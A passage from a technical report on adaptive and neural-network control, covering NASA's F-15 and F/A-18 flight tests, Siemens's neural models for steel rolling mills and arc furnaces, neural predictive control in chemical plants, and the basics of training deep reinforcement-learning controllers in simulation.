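where b is the input signal that the weight W multiplies, e is the error signal, G sets the learning speed and L the leak. The computer updated the weights 80 times a second. Burken and colleagues cite a Lyapunov proof that the tracking error and the weights remain bounded.

To set the dead zones, engineers flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator with no failure and made each dead zone 120% of the recorded error. The network would therefore learn almost nothing on a healthy aircraft.

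### Problems before the first flight

Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that their first design had high feedback gains and coped well with simulated failures, mostly due to the dynamic inversion and its feedback. The gains were high enough to risk exciting vibrations in the aircraft's structure. After the engineers lowered them, the controller coped less well with failures and relied much more on the neural network.

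The inversion also caused difficulty because it used a model of an undamaged, symmetrical aircraft to calculate in advance how much rudder to mix in for a clean roll. When one stabilator was stuck, this mixing caused unwanted motion that the network could not remove, so the team replaced the inversion in the yaw axis with a conventional controller. An entry in NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2005) had already described the problems of combining dynamic inversion with an adaptive network when control surfaces fail.

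Engineers also had to tune much of the design by hand in the piloted simulator. Bomben and colleagues write that this "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure". A controller tuned on particular simulated failures may handle those well but do poorly on others.

### The floating limiter

The learning software ran on a single computer with no backup, while the F-15's normal flight control system had four redundant channels. The worst fault the team considered was a "hardover", in which the network suddenly commands a large correction and holds it. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, uses a simulated pitch hardover to show why simple limits were inadequate. An acceleration limit switched the network off at 6 g, but the aircraft was already rotating so fast that the acceleration peaked at about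 10.5 g. In another simulated hardover, the load on the forward fuselage exceeded twice its design limit.

A fixed cap on the network's commands would have prevented this, but a network limited to small commands could not have rebalanced a damaged aircraft. The floating limiter solved the problem by putting a window around the network's current command. Within the window, the command could change as fast as the actuators allowed. The window could follow the command only slowly, so a large correction had to build up gradually.

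If a command reached the edge of the window, the limiter slowed the command to the window's drift rate, stopped the learning and started a timer. After a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, or a tenth of a second in pitch, the limiter disengaged the network and returned the aircraft to its conventional control laws. It did this immediately if the command crossed a fixed outer limit. With the floating limiter, the simulated pitch hardover peaked at about 2.3 g.

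The permitted drift rate had to change during a test. Before a failure, the network had little to correct, so the window could drift only very slowly. For a stabilator stuck at its normal position, the window in pitch could drift 50 times as fast in the three seconds after the failure as before it, and 90 times as fast after that. These settings depended on the type and size of the failure, which the engineers knew because they had programmed it. An aircraft with real damage would have to detect the failure or use a compromise setting.

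Bomben and colleagues report that the limiter caused no nuisance disengagements in normal flying and a few in aggressive flying. It could not detect whether a correction was helpful, and an oscillation small enough to stay inside the window would pass through.

### How pilots rate an aircraft

Test pilots rate an aircraft's handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 for excellent handling to 10 for loss of control. The rating reflects how well the pilot performed a defined task and how much effort it took. Ratings of 1 to 3 are Level 1, meaning the aircraft needs no improvement. Ratings of 4 to 6 are Level 2, with deficiencies that warrant improvement, and 7 to 9 are Level 3, with major deficiencies.

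Pilots rate pilot-induced oscillation on a separate scale from 1 to 6. In this kind of oscillation, the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response get out of step. The pilot pushes the nose down, the aircraft responds late, and by then the pilot is already pulling up. This is the delayed feedback loop described at the beginning of this report, with a human as part of the controller. Trying harder raises the gain and makes the oscillation worse. A rating of 1 means no undesirable motion, 4 means oscillations that do not grow, and 5 means oscillations that grow when the pilot attempts tight control.

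In the main F-15 task, the pilot flew in formation with an F-18 and tried to keep his wingtip lined up with a small area around the other aircraft's cockpit. He rated "gross acquisition" (moving quickly back into position) and "fine tracking" (holding the position precisely). A harder task was to keep the gun sight on an F-18 in a 3 g turn. All the rated flights were at about 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75.

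### The 2006 flights

NASA simulated two kinds of failure. The canards normally moved with the angle of attack to keep the aircraft stable. In the canard failure, the computer multiplied this movement by a number below 1. The most severe value the pilots rated in 2006 was −0.5, which moved the canards in the wrong direction. In the stabilator failure, the computer froze the left stabilator at its trim position for level flight, or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. A pitch command then produced half the expected pitching moment and also rolled the aircraft. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that it produced more roll than pitch.

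These are the ratings for fine tracking in formation. With no failure, both pilots gave a 2 or better.

| Failure | Pilot | Handling, network off | Handling, network on | Oscillation, network off | Oscillation, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canard, −0.5 | A | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Canard, −0.5 | B | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Stabilator at trim | A | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 | 4, then 3 | 4, improving to 3 |
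| Stabilator at trim | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll | 4 | 2 in pitch, 4 in roll |
| Stabilator, −2 degrees | A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Stabilator, −2 degrees | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll | 2 | 2 in pitch, 5 in roll |
| Stabilator, −4 degrees | A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Stabilator, −4 degrees | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll | 2 | 2 in pitch, 2 in roll |

The network helped both pilots with the canard failure, although pilot B's rating for gross acquisition worsened from 3 to 4. With the stabilator failure, it helped pilot A slightly or not at all and caused a serious roll oscillation for pilot B in two of three cases.

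Results in the 3 g turns were also mixed. With the stabilator frozen at trim, the network improved pilot A's rating for gross acquisition from 5 to 3 and left his rating for fine tracking at 4. With the stabilator at −2 degrees, it worsened pilot B's ratings for fine tracking from 2.5 to 6 in pitch and from 3 to 6 in roll. NASA had challenged the team to improve handling by a full level under a simulated failure. The network did so in some of these comparisons but made handling a level or more worse in others.

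Some of the benefits were measurable. In pilot A's flight with the stabilator at −2 degrees, the network reduced the unwanted roll response to pitch inputs by about 30% near the aircraft's natural frequency. That frequency also rose from about 2.1 to nearly 3 radians per second, so the aircraft responded faster. Pilot A said the aircraft felt "more like the baseline airplane". Bomben and colleagues also report that the network did no harm when there was no failure, and that sensor noise did not disrupt the learning.

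Still, two pilots with mostly one rating each per condition are too few to establish a difference of one point. Both pilots belonged to the project, and they knew when the network was on, since engaging it could take 14 switch and button presses. They were also learning as they flew. Pilot A first rated the trim failure 6 for gross acquisition and 5 for fine tracking, but a fault in a control channel ended that flight before he could try the network. On a later flight, he rated the same failure 3 for both tasks with the network still off. His ratings with the network on look much better than those from the first flight, but no better than those from the later flight with it off.

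Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that pilots had begun, without noticing, to move the stick diagonally to cancel the roll. The failures were milder than the team wanted, which left the network little to improve. Bomben and colleagues recommended bringing in guest pilots who had not practised on the smaller failures.

### Why pilot B's aircraft oscillated

To find the cause of the two ratings of 7, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes took the network's weights from the end of each formation flight, froze them in a linear model of the aircraft, and calculated its response to stick movements. The two flights stood out because their roll response dropped sharply above 4 to 5 radians per second, whereas a normal aircraft's roll response fades gradually as the stick moves faster.

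They then changed one weight at a time for the −2 degree flight. Most of the trouble came from WQ4, a weight in the pitch network that fed roll signals into the pitch controls and had reached 0.33. Setting it to zero made the roll response look normal again but increased the unwanted pitching from sideways stick movements.

Adjusting the weight WP1 in the roll network was a better fix. Moving it from −0.15 to its limit of −0.50 restored the roll response without changing WQ4 and with no apparent drawback. In pilot B's flight at −4 degrees, WQ4 was also fairly high, but WP1 offset its effect, and he rated that flight 4 in roll.

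WP1 had not changed enough in the −2 degree flight because the learning rule had a dead zone, treating errors below a threshold as zero. Formation flying is mainly a pitch task, so roll errors were small and stayed below the threshold even during the oscillation. As a result, the roll network did not learn during that time, although the pitch network continued to.

The stability proof did not rule out this oscillation, because an error can oscillate inside the dead zone indefinitely and still be bounded. The proof also didn't include the pilot, who was part of the oscillating loop. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes concluded that the dead zone should be smaller, but warned against making the network too sensitive.

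### Better stability margins from weights that did not settle

The canard failure gave the clearest evidence in the network's favour. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* estimates the stability margins using data from later flights with more severe failures. A destabilised aircraft needs a minimum amount of feedback to stay stable, so the gain margin here is how far the feedback gain could fall before the aircraft became unstable.

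| Canard multiplier | Gain margin, network off | Gain margin, network on | Phase margin, network off | Phase margin, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5.3 dB | 6.3 dB | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 3.1 dB | 6.5 dB | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 2.5 dB | 4.6 dB | 28° | 41° |
| −1.5 | 1.7 dB | 5.0 dB | 17° | 46° |
| −1.75 | 0.6 dB | not flown | 12° | not flown |

At −1.5, an 18% drop in gain would have made the aircraft unstable with the network off, compared with 44% with it on. The network brought the phase margin back above the customary 45 degrees and the gain margin close to the customary 6 decibels. These results don't depend on a pilot's opinion or on how well he had adapted to the failure.

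However, Bosworth calculated the margins with the weights fixed at their averages over a test manoeuvre, whereas in flight they kept changing. The manoeuvre was a frequency sweep, in which the pilot moves the stick back and forth faster and faster. When the pilot repeated it at −1.5 without resetting the network, one weight reached its limit and the feedback gain rose further. The aircraft followed the reference model more closely, but its margin against too much gain shrank, and a resonance began to appear at about 15 radians per second. Bosworth warned that further learning could eventually make the aircraft's structure vibrate.

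Rohrs's simulated controllers and the one-state example in the previous section went wrong in the same way. No aircraft can follow a very fast stick movement exactly, so the weights could not remove all of the error, and the learning rule kept raising the gain to reduce what remained. The rule had no measure of stability margin, so it could react to an excessive gain only after an oscillation had begun. Pilots don't normally fly frequency sweeps, but Bosworth thought gusts or a sudden manoeuvre to avoid a collision might have a similar effect.

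### The revised F-15 controller

Burken and colleagues traced much of the trouble in the 2006 version to the signals they had given the network. Several inputs included the output of the PID controller, which is computed from the tracking error. The learning signal is computed from the same error. If the input b is roughly proportional to the error, b = ce, the main part of the learning rule becomes

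dW/dt = −G c e².

As in Rohrs's counterexample, the weight moves in only one direction as long as there is any error. On the F-15, corrections took 50 to 60 milliseconds to travel between the network's computer and the flight computer, and this delay meant some error always remained. NASA had made the dead zones large partly to limit this growth, and one of them kept WP1 from changing.

The revised controller had five changes:

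- The network no longer received the PID controller's output.
- Each axis had a single dead zone, in place of a separate one for every input. The roll dead zone was 2 degrees per second.
- The yaw network learned from errors in sideslip, the angle between the aircraft's nose and its direction of flight.
- Learning slowed down during large manoeuvres. The rule divided the learning speed by one plus a measure of the signals' size.
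- The weights leaked steadily towards zero, as in σ-modification.

With separate dead zones, related weights had not learned together, because some zones blocked almost all of their input while others passed almost all of it. Slowing the learning during large manoeuvres addresses the MIT rule's weakness with large commands.

The team froze the left stabilator at trim and compared flights with no network, the 2006 network and the revised network. In one manoeuvre, a roll from one bank angle to another, the largest roll-rate error was about 14 degrees per second without a network, about the same or worse with the 2006 network, and 7 with the revised network. Average ratings for fine tracking in formation were 4 without a network, 5 with the 2006 network and 3 with the revised network.

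The improvement in tracking is convincing, but the rating averages are weak evidence. In 2006, pilot A gave the old version a 3 in roll and pilot B gave it a 7, so its poor average of 5 comes entirely from pilot B's oscillation. Burken and colleagues say that a definitive rating would need more data. They also made all the changes at once, so we can't tell from the flights how much each one contributed.

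### Simpler controllers on the F/A-18

NASA next asked how simple an adaptive controller could be and still help. *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, by Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues, describes tests of three controllers without neural networks on a modified F/A-18. The simplest had effectively one adjustable gain in pitch and one in roll. The second had the same gains but adjusted them more slowly during large motions, and its learning rule included a term to damp oscillations in the gains. The third added another adjustable number in each axis to cancel outside disturbances.

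One simulated failure removed 80% of the aircraft's pitch damping, its natural resistance to pitching motion. Another reversed the sign of the roll damping, so that a roll tended to speed up. Two pilots flew the aircraft with each failure. All three controllers improved the ratings for gross acquisition, but their benefit in fine tracking was small or inconsistent. On the healthy aircraft, the first two kept Level 1 handling, while the third was rated 5 for gross acquisition because its extra term interfered with the pilot's pitch commands.

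In simulation, the simplest controller sometimes adapted so far that the control surfaces reached their maximum speed and the loop became unstable. The designers created the second version to prevent this. In flight, however, the simplest controller showed no significant side effects, and the second produced a severe roll oscillation.

The oscillation began in formation flight, when air swirling off the lead aircraft's wingtip pushed the test aircraft into a steady roll error. Leaving out the terms that slow and damp the learning, the rule for the roll gain θ was

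dθ/dt = Γ e p,

where p is the roll rate, e the roll-rate error and Γ the learning speed. If e is constant, θ changes in proportion to the roll rate, which means that it follows the bank angle and no longer has anything to do with the damping it is supposed to correct. The gain had started at the right value to cancel the failure. Within a few seconds it drifted to zero and then to the opposite value, which doubled the failure's effect.

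The pilot repeated the task, and the published rating is for the second attempt, so the ratings alone don't reflect the most serious event of the series. Hanson and colleagues suggest filtering steady signals out of the learning rule, which had already worked in the pitch axis.

*Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity*, a companion paper by Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues, reports tests of failures that mixed pitch and roll. In one, sideways stick movements also acted as pitch commands, and the most complex controller restored all three pilots' fine-tracking ratings to those for the healthy aircraft. With the left stabilator frozen, all three controllers greatly reduced one pilot's roll error, but the ratings hardly changed. The other pilot gave every version the same fine-tracking rating, including the one without adaptation. Pilots also care whether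 an aircraft is predictable, and a gain that keeps changing can reduce tracking error while making the aircraft harder to predict.

### What entered production

Schaefer and colleagues wrote in 2011 that the US Federal Aviation Administration had not certified any adaptive controller for commercial aircraft. The clearest case of production use is the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one. In the IEEE Control Systems Society's *Robust Adaptive Control for the Joint Direct Attack Munition* (2014), Kevin Wise and Eugene Lavretsky of Boeing describe how adaptive control first went into the 500-pound version to handle differences in the bombs' aerodynamics and mass.

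A laser-guided version also went into production later. Its adaptive controller supplements a conventional one and acts only if the weapon starts to deviate from its expected behaviour. This let Boeing add the laser sensor to the nose without expensive wind-tunnel tests. Wise and Lavretsky wrote their account for a collection of success stories, and it includes no failure rates. It describes the method as adaptive control and does not mention a neural network.

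A bomb is an easier case than a fighter because it has no pilot whose reactions could combine with the learning to cause an oscillation. It also has a range of about 28 kilometres and flies for a few minutes at most, so slow drift has little time to build up.

NASA has since added a simple adaptive element to the autopilot of its Space Launch System rocket, after testing it on an F/A-18. It raises the overall control gain when the rocket's response departs from the model and lowers it when the rocket begins to oscillate. It has no network weights to learn. The rocket first flew in November 2022.

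## Neural networks in steelworks and process plants

Siemens was using neural networks in steel rolling mills by about 1993, more than a decade before NASA's F-15 flights. By 1997 it had installed over 100 of them, according to Schlang, Broese and colleagues in *Neural Networks for Process Control in Steel Manufacturing*. Most of these networks predicted temperatures, forces and widths, while conventional controllers moved the actuators.

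### What a rolling mill has to predict

A hot strip mill rolls a heated slab of steel into a long, thin strip. A roughing mill first thins the slab, and its vertical rolls, called edgers, set the width. A finishing mill then rolls the strip to its final thickness. Water cools the strip, and a coiler winds it up.

In a steel rolling mill, feedback controllers adjust the rolls as the strip passes, but the front of the strip has gone by before they settle. A computer therefore calculates the mill's settings before each strip arrives. Once the strip is through, the computer compares its predictions with the measurements and adjusts its models for the next strip.

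The edgers control a strip's width only in the roughing mill, and the finishing mill then changes it by an amount that depends on the steel, its temperature and the reduction in thickness. Because this change is hard to predict, mills roll each strip a few millimetres too wide, trim it and remelt the trimmings. Siemens had no adequate physical model of the change in width, so it trained a neural network on records of earlier strips to predict it. The network cut the average excess width by 1 millimetre, which Siemens valued at several million German marks a year.

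### Learning the physical model's error

For temperature and rolling force, physical models did exist, but they weren't accurate enough for a particular mill. Schlang, Feldkeller and colleagues, in *Neural Computation in Steel Industry*, describe how Siemens combined the two:

prediction = physical model + network,

where the network learns only the physical model's error. The network's output can also multiply the physical model's instead of adding to it.

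Suppose the heaviest product a mill has rolled needs a force of 20 meganewtons and the physical model predicts 19. The network learns to add 1. A new product then needs 30, and the physical model, again 5% low, predicts 28.5. If the network still adds 1, the total is 29.5. A network that had learned the whole force from data would probably level off near 20, because S-shaped units flatten outside their training range. Siemens kept the physical model largely because only it could handle new operating points. The physical model also let engineers interpret the results, and an unusually large correction was a sign that either the model or the network had gone badly wrong.

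Siemens's first attempts, with standard networks trained once and then frozen, had failed. Schlang and colleagues blame this partly on drift: as the rolls wear, the correct output for a given strip changes from day to day. They also blame the large number of inputs, since the rolling force depends on more than 20, and the clustering of the data, which has large gaps because a mill makes many strips to similar recipes. Röscheisen and colleagues, in *Neural Control for Rolling Mills*, had already tackled the shortage of data by building imperfect physical theory into the network. Their network was more accurate than both standard backpropagation and the best existing method for the mill.

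To measure the effect of drift, Siemens ran two copies of the same trained network but let only one keep learning. Both predicted the temperature of each strip as it left the finishing mill. Over about 3000 strips, or roughly ten days' production, the frozen network's error rose to as much as 8 kelvins, while the adapting network's stayed near 1 kelvin. At strip 1900, the engineers let a copy of the frozen network start learning again. Its error fell to about that of the adapting network within 100 strips, so the earlier rise in error was due to changes in the mill, not a flaw in the network.

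Siemens reported these gains in accuracy:

| Prediction | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature after the finishing mill | Frozen network against adapting network | Error up to 8 K against about 1 K |
| Temperature at the coiler | Without and with a network | Error fell from 22 to 15 K |
| Force in cold rolling | Best adaptive linear correction against adaptive network | 25% more accurate |
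| Force in hot rolling | Physical model without and with a network | Over 20% more accurate |

The coiler result comes from one mill with a very short cooling section and more than 250 grades of steel, which made control difficult and left much room for improvement. The 25% figure comes from simulations on recorded data from a cold rolling mill at Voest, an Austrian steelmaker. It is still useful because the linear method also adapted online, which made the comparison fair.

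A new mill has no records to train on, and collecting enough can take several weeks. Siemens started such mills with a very small network that learned from each strip, and relied almost entirely on the physical model for the first few strips. As data accumulated, the computer trained larger networks in the background and swapped them in. After about 2000 strips, the temperature predictions were as good as those of networks trained in advance.

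### Adapting between strips

Schlang and colleagues argued that these networks needed no stability proof because they mostly supplied set points (target values) to conventional PID controllers and sat outside the feedback loop. They were outside the loop while a strip was in the mill, but the adjustment after each strip affected the next prediction, which created a slower feedback loop from strip to strip.

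Suppose the physical model has a constant error and the learning rule corrects a fraction η of the remaining error after each strip. Each strip then multiplies the error by 1 − η, so the error dies out for any η between 0 and 2. If the computer has to set up the next strip before the last measurements arrive, the loop has a one-step delay and η must stay below 1. A value of 0.1 is well within both limits and still removes about two-thirds of the error in ten strips. A real network is harder to analyse, because a correction for one grade of steel can worsen the prediction for another. Siemens drew on the theory of stable adaptive systems to design its learning rules. *Method for controlling and pre-setting a steelworks or parts of a steelworks*, a rolling-mill patent, also varies the learning rate.

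In one Siemens application, the network itself set the movements of the edgers. The ends of a strip tend to come out too narrow, in the shape of a fish tail, unless the edgers move as the ends pass. A physical model could predict the shape from the edgers' movements, but using it to find the movements for a desired shape took too long when the slab went through several times. Siemens therefore trained a network to calculate the movements from the desired shape, passing the width error back through the physical model. Nguyen and Widrow had trained their truck controller in much the same way, but they passed the error back through a second network.

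### Electric arc furnaces

An electric arc furnace melts scrap with arcs from graphite electrodes, usually three, each carrying 20,000 to 100,000 amperes. A regulator raises and lowers the electrodes to keep their currents near the set points as the scrap below melts and collapses. Longer arcs use the electrical supply more efficiently but become unstable beyond a certain length.

Staib and Staib's patent, *Control system for electric arc furnace*, replaced the conventional regulator with a neural one. One network moved the electrodes and a second emulated the furnace, as in the truck backer-upper. The networks first trained while a conventional regulator ran the furnace, then took over and kept learning. Neural Applications sold a controller of this kind, developed in 1991. IndustryWeek's *Intelligent process-optimization system* gives the vendor's figures of more than 30 sites and energy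 savings of 8%, but doesn't explain how the savings were measured.

Siemens also used its hybrid method on arc furnaces. A physical model and an adaptive network together calculated the best set points, and a conventional regulator held the furnace to them. After trials at a pilot plant in Bochum, Krupp put the system on its main stainless-steel furnace in September 1994. Siemens estimated from the pilot results that the system would save about a million dollars a year in energy.

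The Staibs' use of a network was bolder than any of Siemens's predictions. A bad output from their network would move an electrode the wrong way, whereas one from Siemens's would give the regulator a poor target. The electrodes travel at only about 4 centimetres a second, which limits how quickly such a mistake can grow, but the Staibs called precise control an essential safety requirement.

### Networks inside predictive control

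Refineries and chemical plants were already using model-based predictive control. *Industrial Model Predictive Control* (Badgwell and Qin, 2002) describes the usual arrangement, in which the predictive controller runs about once a minute and sends set points to PID loops that run every second.

Most model predictive controllers used linear models, which work well for a plant that stays near one operating point, but a polymer reactor moves between operating points as it makes different grades. In *Neural Network Based Model Predictive Control*, Piche, Keeler and colleagues describe a controller from Pavilion Technologies for such plants. Companies had years of operating records, but these contained little information about how quickly a plant responds, because feedback control was usually running when the data were recorded. Tests that would show this were too disruptive to repeat at every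 operating point. Pavilion therefore used the records to train a network that predicted only where the outputs would finally settle, and fitted a simple linear model for the speed of response. When the set point changed, the controller took the plant's gain (the change in output per unit of input) from the network at the start and end of the move, and interpolated between the two values.

Good control depends heavily on an accurate gain. In the earlier example of internal-model control, each step multiplies the error by 1 − g/m, where g is the plant's gain and m is the model's. With m fixed at 1, one step removes the error where g is 1, but where g is 10 each step makes the error nine times as large and reverses its sign. On a polyethylene reactor at Chevron's plant in Cedar Bayou, Texas, some gains varied by a factor of ten or more.

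Pavilion trained the network for that reactor on two years of records covering every product. According to Piche and colleagues, the variance of the main quality measure halved, grade changes took half as long, and unscheduled shutdowns stopped. These are the vendor's figures for one plant, but the controller had been running there for two years when they reported them.

### Wrong-signed gains and extrapolation

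A network can predict outputs well and still have the wrong gain, just as the estimate in the section on stability proofs had the wrong slope. If the plant's true gain is 1 and the model's is −0.5, the controller opens valves it should close, and each step triples the error. A model gain of 0.1 has the right sign but makes the controller overreact, so each step multiplies the error by −9. Commercial controllers also penalise large moves, which reduces the overreaction but doesn't correct a wrong sign.

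Vendors protected their controllers in several ways. Pavilion let engineers set upper and lower bounds on the gains. In the same example, with a true gain of 1, keeping the model's gain between 0.6 and 3 would shrink the error by at least a third at every step. Aspen Technology's Aspen Target added a network to a complete linear model and calculated a confidence index as it ran. Qin and Badgwell (2003) explain that when the index indicated that the network was unreliable, the controller gradually turned off the network and relied on the linear model. Martin proposed a third method for Pavilion in *Designing Neural Network Gain Models That Extrapolate for NMPC*, in which a network modifies a physical equation and the equation handles extrapolation.

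The harshest criticism came from within the industry, in Turner and Guiver's *The State Space Bounded Derivative Network*, which gave ten reasons for never using neural networks in any control system that directly affects a process plant. They argued that limits on individual gains are not enough because training checks them at only a small sample of operating points. Even correct limits can fail when several inputs act together. Suppose one output responds to two inputs with gains of 1 and 0.99, and another with gains of 1 and 1. To raise the second output by 1 without changing the first, the controller has to move the inputs by −99 and +100, although every gain looks reasonable. Linear predictive controllers had this problem too, but many could detect or limit it.

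Turner and Guiver addressed this by giving the units a different response curve. Their example, log(cosh x) + 1.1x, has a slope of tanh x + 1.1, which always lies between 0.1 and 2.1. Engineers can calculate limits on the whole model's slope from its weights, and outside the range of the training data the model continues in a straight line instead of going flat.

Turner and Guiver worked for Aspen Technology, which was selling this model in a new product. Their published example, a grade change on a German polyethylene plant, was a simulation. Their model also has layers of units and trained weights, so most engineers would call it a neural network. Their technical criticisms are sound, but they apply to networks with unrestricted slopes, not to learned models in general.

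Neural networks remained a small part of predictive control. Qin and Badgwell's 1999 survey of vendors counted 4542 linear applications and 93 nonlinear ones. The two products that used neural networks accounted for 49 of the 93, or about 1% of all applications in the survey. The vendors decided for themselves what counted as an application, so the numbers are rough. Badgwell and Qin found that companies used nonlinear control mainly on small problems where linear control had done poorly, such as polymer processing.

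### Why these plants suited neural networks

Steelworks and process plants left enough time for slow computers to make predictions and for engineers to check them. A rolling mill's computer had until the next strip to learn from the last one, and many chemical processes take hours to settle. The plants also produced plenty of data under the conditions in which the network would operate, whereas the F-15's network had to learn about each new failure in flight.

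Mistakes usually cost little. A strip that is too wide needs trimming, and a reactor makes some substandard polymer at every change of grade anyway. In most of these systems the network could only correct a physical model or suggest a set point within fixed limits, and a conventional controller carried on if the suggestion was poor. The Staibs' furnace regulator is the clearest exception, and it shows that a conventional controller underneath was not strictly necessary. Nearly all the evidence comes from companies that sold the systems and had little reason to publish failures, although Siemens's account of its first attempts is unusually frank.

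### From the 1990s to 2026

Siemens later made its networks a larger part of its physical models. Döll and Nothegger (2011), in *Modern Process Models to Improve Product Quality on Plate Mills*, write that the networks had gone from making simple corrections to representing physical quantities, such as the stress at which a steel begins to deform permanently. That stress depends on the steel's chemical composition in ways that engineers could describe only from data. Because the physics is the same in every mill, a network trained on data from other mills could be useful from the first plate.

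The basic design is still in use. *Intelligent Combination of Basic Automation, Process Automation and Sensors Reduces Width Tolerances* (Rein, Gurrath and Tran, 2026) describes a system from Primetals Technologies that sets the edgers with physical models and online neural adaptation. A radar gauge and fast conventional control then correct the remaining width errors. Researchers are still refining the method. *Development of Numerical Model Based Deep Learning for the Roll Force Prediction* (Cho and Kim, 2025) describes a deep network based on a numerical model of rolling at the Korean steelmaker POSCO. *An Analytical Predictor Machine Learning Corrector Scheme* (2025) uses machine learning to correct simple formulas for the spreading of strips to match detailed simulations.

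Salzgitter Flachstahl's *Automatic Temperature Control (ATC) for hot strip mill* (2025) describes how the German steelmaker replaced a neural network that had helped approve finished strips for over 20 years. The network judged whether each strip's temperature was acceptable but did not control the mill. The steel grades and the process had changed, and the company found it had too little suitable data to train a new one. It chose written rules instead, with an expert reviewing any strip outside the tolerances.

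ABB has tried a neural network as a temperature sensor in arc furnaces. Steelworkers usually measure the melt's temperature once per batch, with the power off, using a probe that the heat destroys. ABB's *Measuring the melt* (2024) reports that a network could estimate the temperature continuously from the warming of the furnace's cooling water. The network was a proof of concept, and ABB was working to add it to its control platform.

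The largest recent claims come from China. Nanjing Iron & Steel and Huawei announced in October 2026 that they had combined AI models with metallurgical ones across the steelmaker's plants. *From Expertise to Intelligence* (2026), their press release on LiveNews.co.nz, reports that the hit rate for rolling-force predictions rose from 88% to 98%, but doesn't define a hit. Another model predicts blast-furnace temperatures two hours ahead, and human operators act on the forecast. According to Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026), Bao Gang United Steel has gone further and replaced manual judgement in smelting with a fully closed-loop AI system. That system and the reinforcement-learning controllers that engineers have tried in chemical plants and data centres give learned models much more control than Siemens's networks had in the 1990s.

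## Deep reinforcement learning on physical machines: how it is done and what it achieved

Siemens's networks learned from the records of mills that were already running. Reinforcement learning doesn't need such records, because the controller produces its own data by trial and error. In deep reinforcement learning, the controller, called a policy, is a network with several layers. The pole balancer of 1983 could fail many times because it was only a simulation, and most modern work also trains in simulation. Engineers let the simulated machine fall over, crash or lose its plasma while the policy learns, often for the equivalent of days of running time, and then copy the finished network to the real machine.

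### The simulator and the reward

The first step is to build a simulator fast enough to run a very large number of trials. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes the whole procedure for ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 32 kilograms. Its walking policy was trained on nine days of simulated time, which took four hours on an ordinary desktop computer.

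The engineer then writes a reward. In drone racing the goal is to fly through a series of gates in the shortest time. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, rewarded progress towards the next gate:

r(k) = d(k−1) − d(k) − 0.01 |ω(k)|,

where d is the distance to the gate's centre and ω is the drone's rotation rate. A crash costs 10 and finishing the race earns 10. A drone that closes from 10 metres to 9.8 metres earns 0.2, less a small penalty for rotating. The progress terms add up to the same total for a slow lap as for a fast one, so the incentive to hurry comes from discounting, which makes later rewards worth less.

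Writing a reward takes some trial and error. Hwangbo and colleagues found that ANYmal learned to stand still when the penalties on torque and joint speed were heavy, and moved unnaturally when they were light. They started the penalties at 30% of their final weight and raised them gradually, so the robot first learned to walk and then learned to do it with less torque and slower joint movements.

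### The policy-gradient objective

During training, the policy chooses its inputs partly at random. Write π(u|x) for the probability that it chooses input u in state x, and θ for the network's weights. Training looks for the weights that maximise

J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where γ discounts later rewards, as in the pole balancer, and E is the average over all the trials the policy might produce. The direction in which to change the weights is

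∇J(θ) = E[R Σ ∇ log π(u|x)],

where R is the total discounted reward of a trial and the sum runs over its steps. In words, the rule makes the inputs in well-rewarded trials more likely.

The unstable plant from the beginning of this report, x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) + u(k), shows how this works. Let the policy be u = −Kx plus random variation with a standard deviation of 0.1, and start with K = 0.5. Take a single step from x = 1, with reward −x(k+1)². Two typical trials are:

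| Input u | Next x | Reward | Change in log π per unit of K | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.6 | −0.36 | +10 | −3.6 |
| −0.4 | 0.8 | −0.64 | −10 | +6.4 |

The estimates average 1.4, which is exactly the slope of the expected reward, so K rises. The calculation never used the number 1.2. Nguyen and Widrow's truck controller needed a second network to supply the effect of the input on the output, whereas here the random variation in the inputs reveals it. The simulator still contains a model of the plant, but the training algorithm only needs to run the simulator.

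The two estimates have opposite signs, and real training must average over millions of steps. A critic reduces this scatter by predicting the average reward, here −0.5. Subtracting the prediction leaves rewards of +0.14 and −0.14, and both estimates become 1.4. Most of the controllers in this section therefore use an actor-critic method. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common choice, also discourages large changes to the policy in any one update.

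Because J is an average, training can favor a policy that occasionally fails. If a crash lowers the total reward by 10, a racing line that adds 0.2 raises J even if it also adds a 1% chance of crashing. J also contains no stability condition, so an unstable policy scores badly only if the instability shows up during the simulated trials.

### Randomising the simulator

A policy can come to depend on details that the simulator gets wrong. Engineers usually guard against this with domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator's parameters from trial to trial and training one policy for all of them.

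In the example plant, training without delay would settle near K = 1.2, which a one-step delay makes unstable. Suppose instead that each trial has a randomly chosen delay of zero, one or two steps. Any gain above 0.57 now diverges in about a third of the trials, and if the trials are long enough, the huge penalties push K into the range from 0.2 to 0.57. The policy is slower than it could be without delay, but it works with all three delays. It would still fail with a delay of five steps, which the trials never included.

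Hwangbo and colleagues trained their controller on 30 versions of ANYmal, with masses up to 15% too high or too low and centres of mass up to 2 centimetres out of place. They also added noise to the measured speeds.

### From simulator to machine

After training, the engineer freezes the weights and removes the random variation, so the slow weight drift that troubled online learning can't occur.

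In most designs, the network's output goes to a fast conventional controller. ANYmal's walking network chose target angles for 12 joints 200 times a second, and a simple feedback rule at each joint turned the target into a torque in newton-metres:

torque = 50 (target angle − angle) − 0.1 (joint speed).

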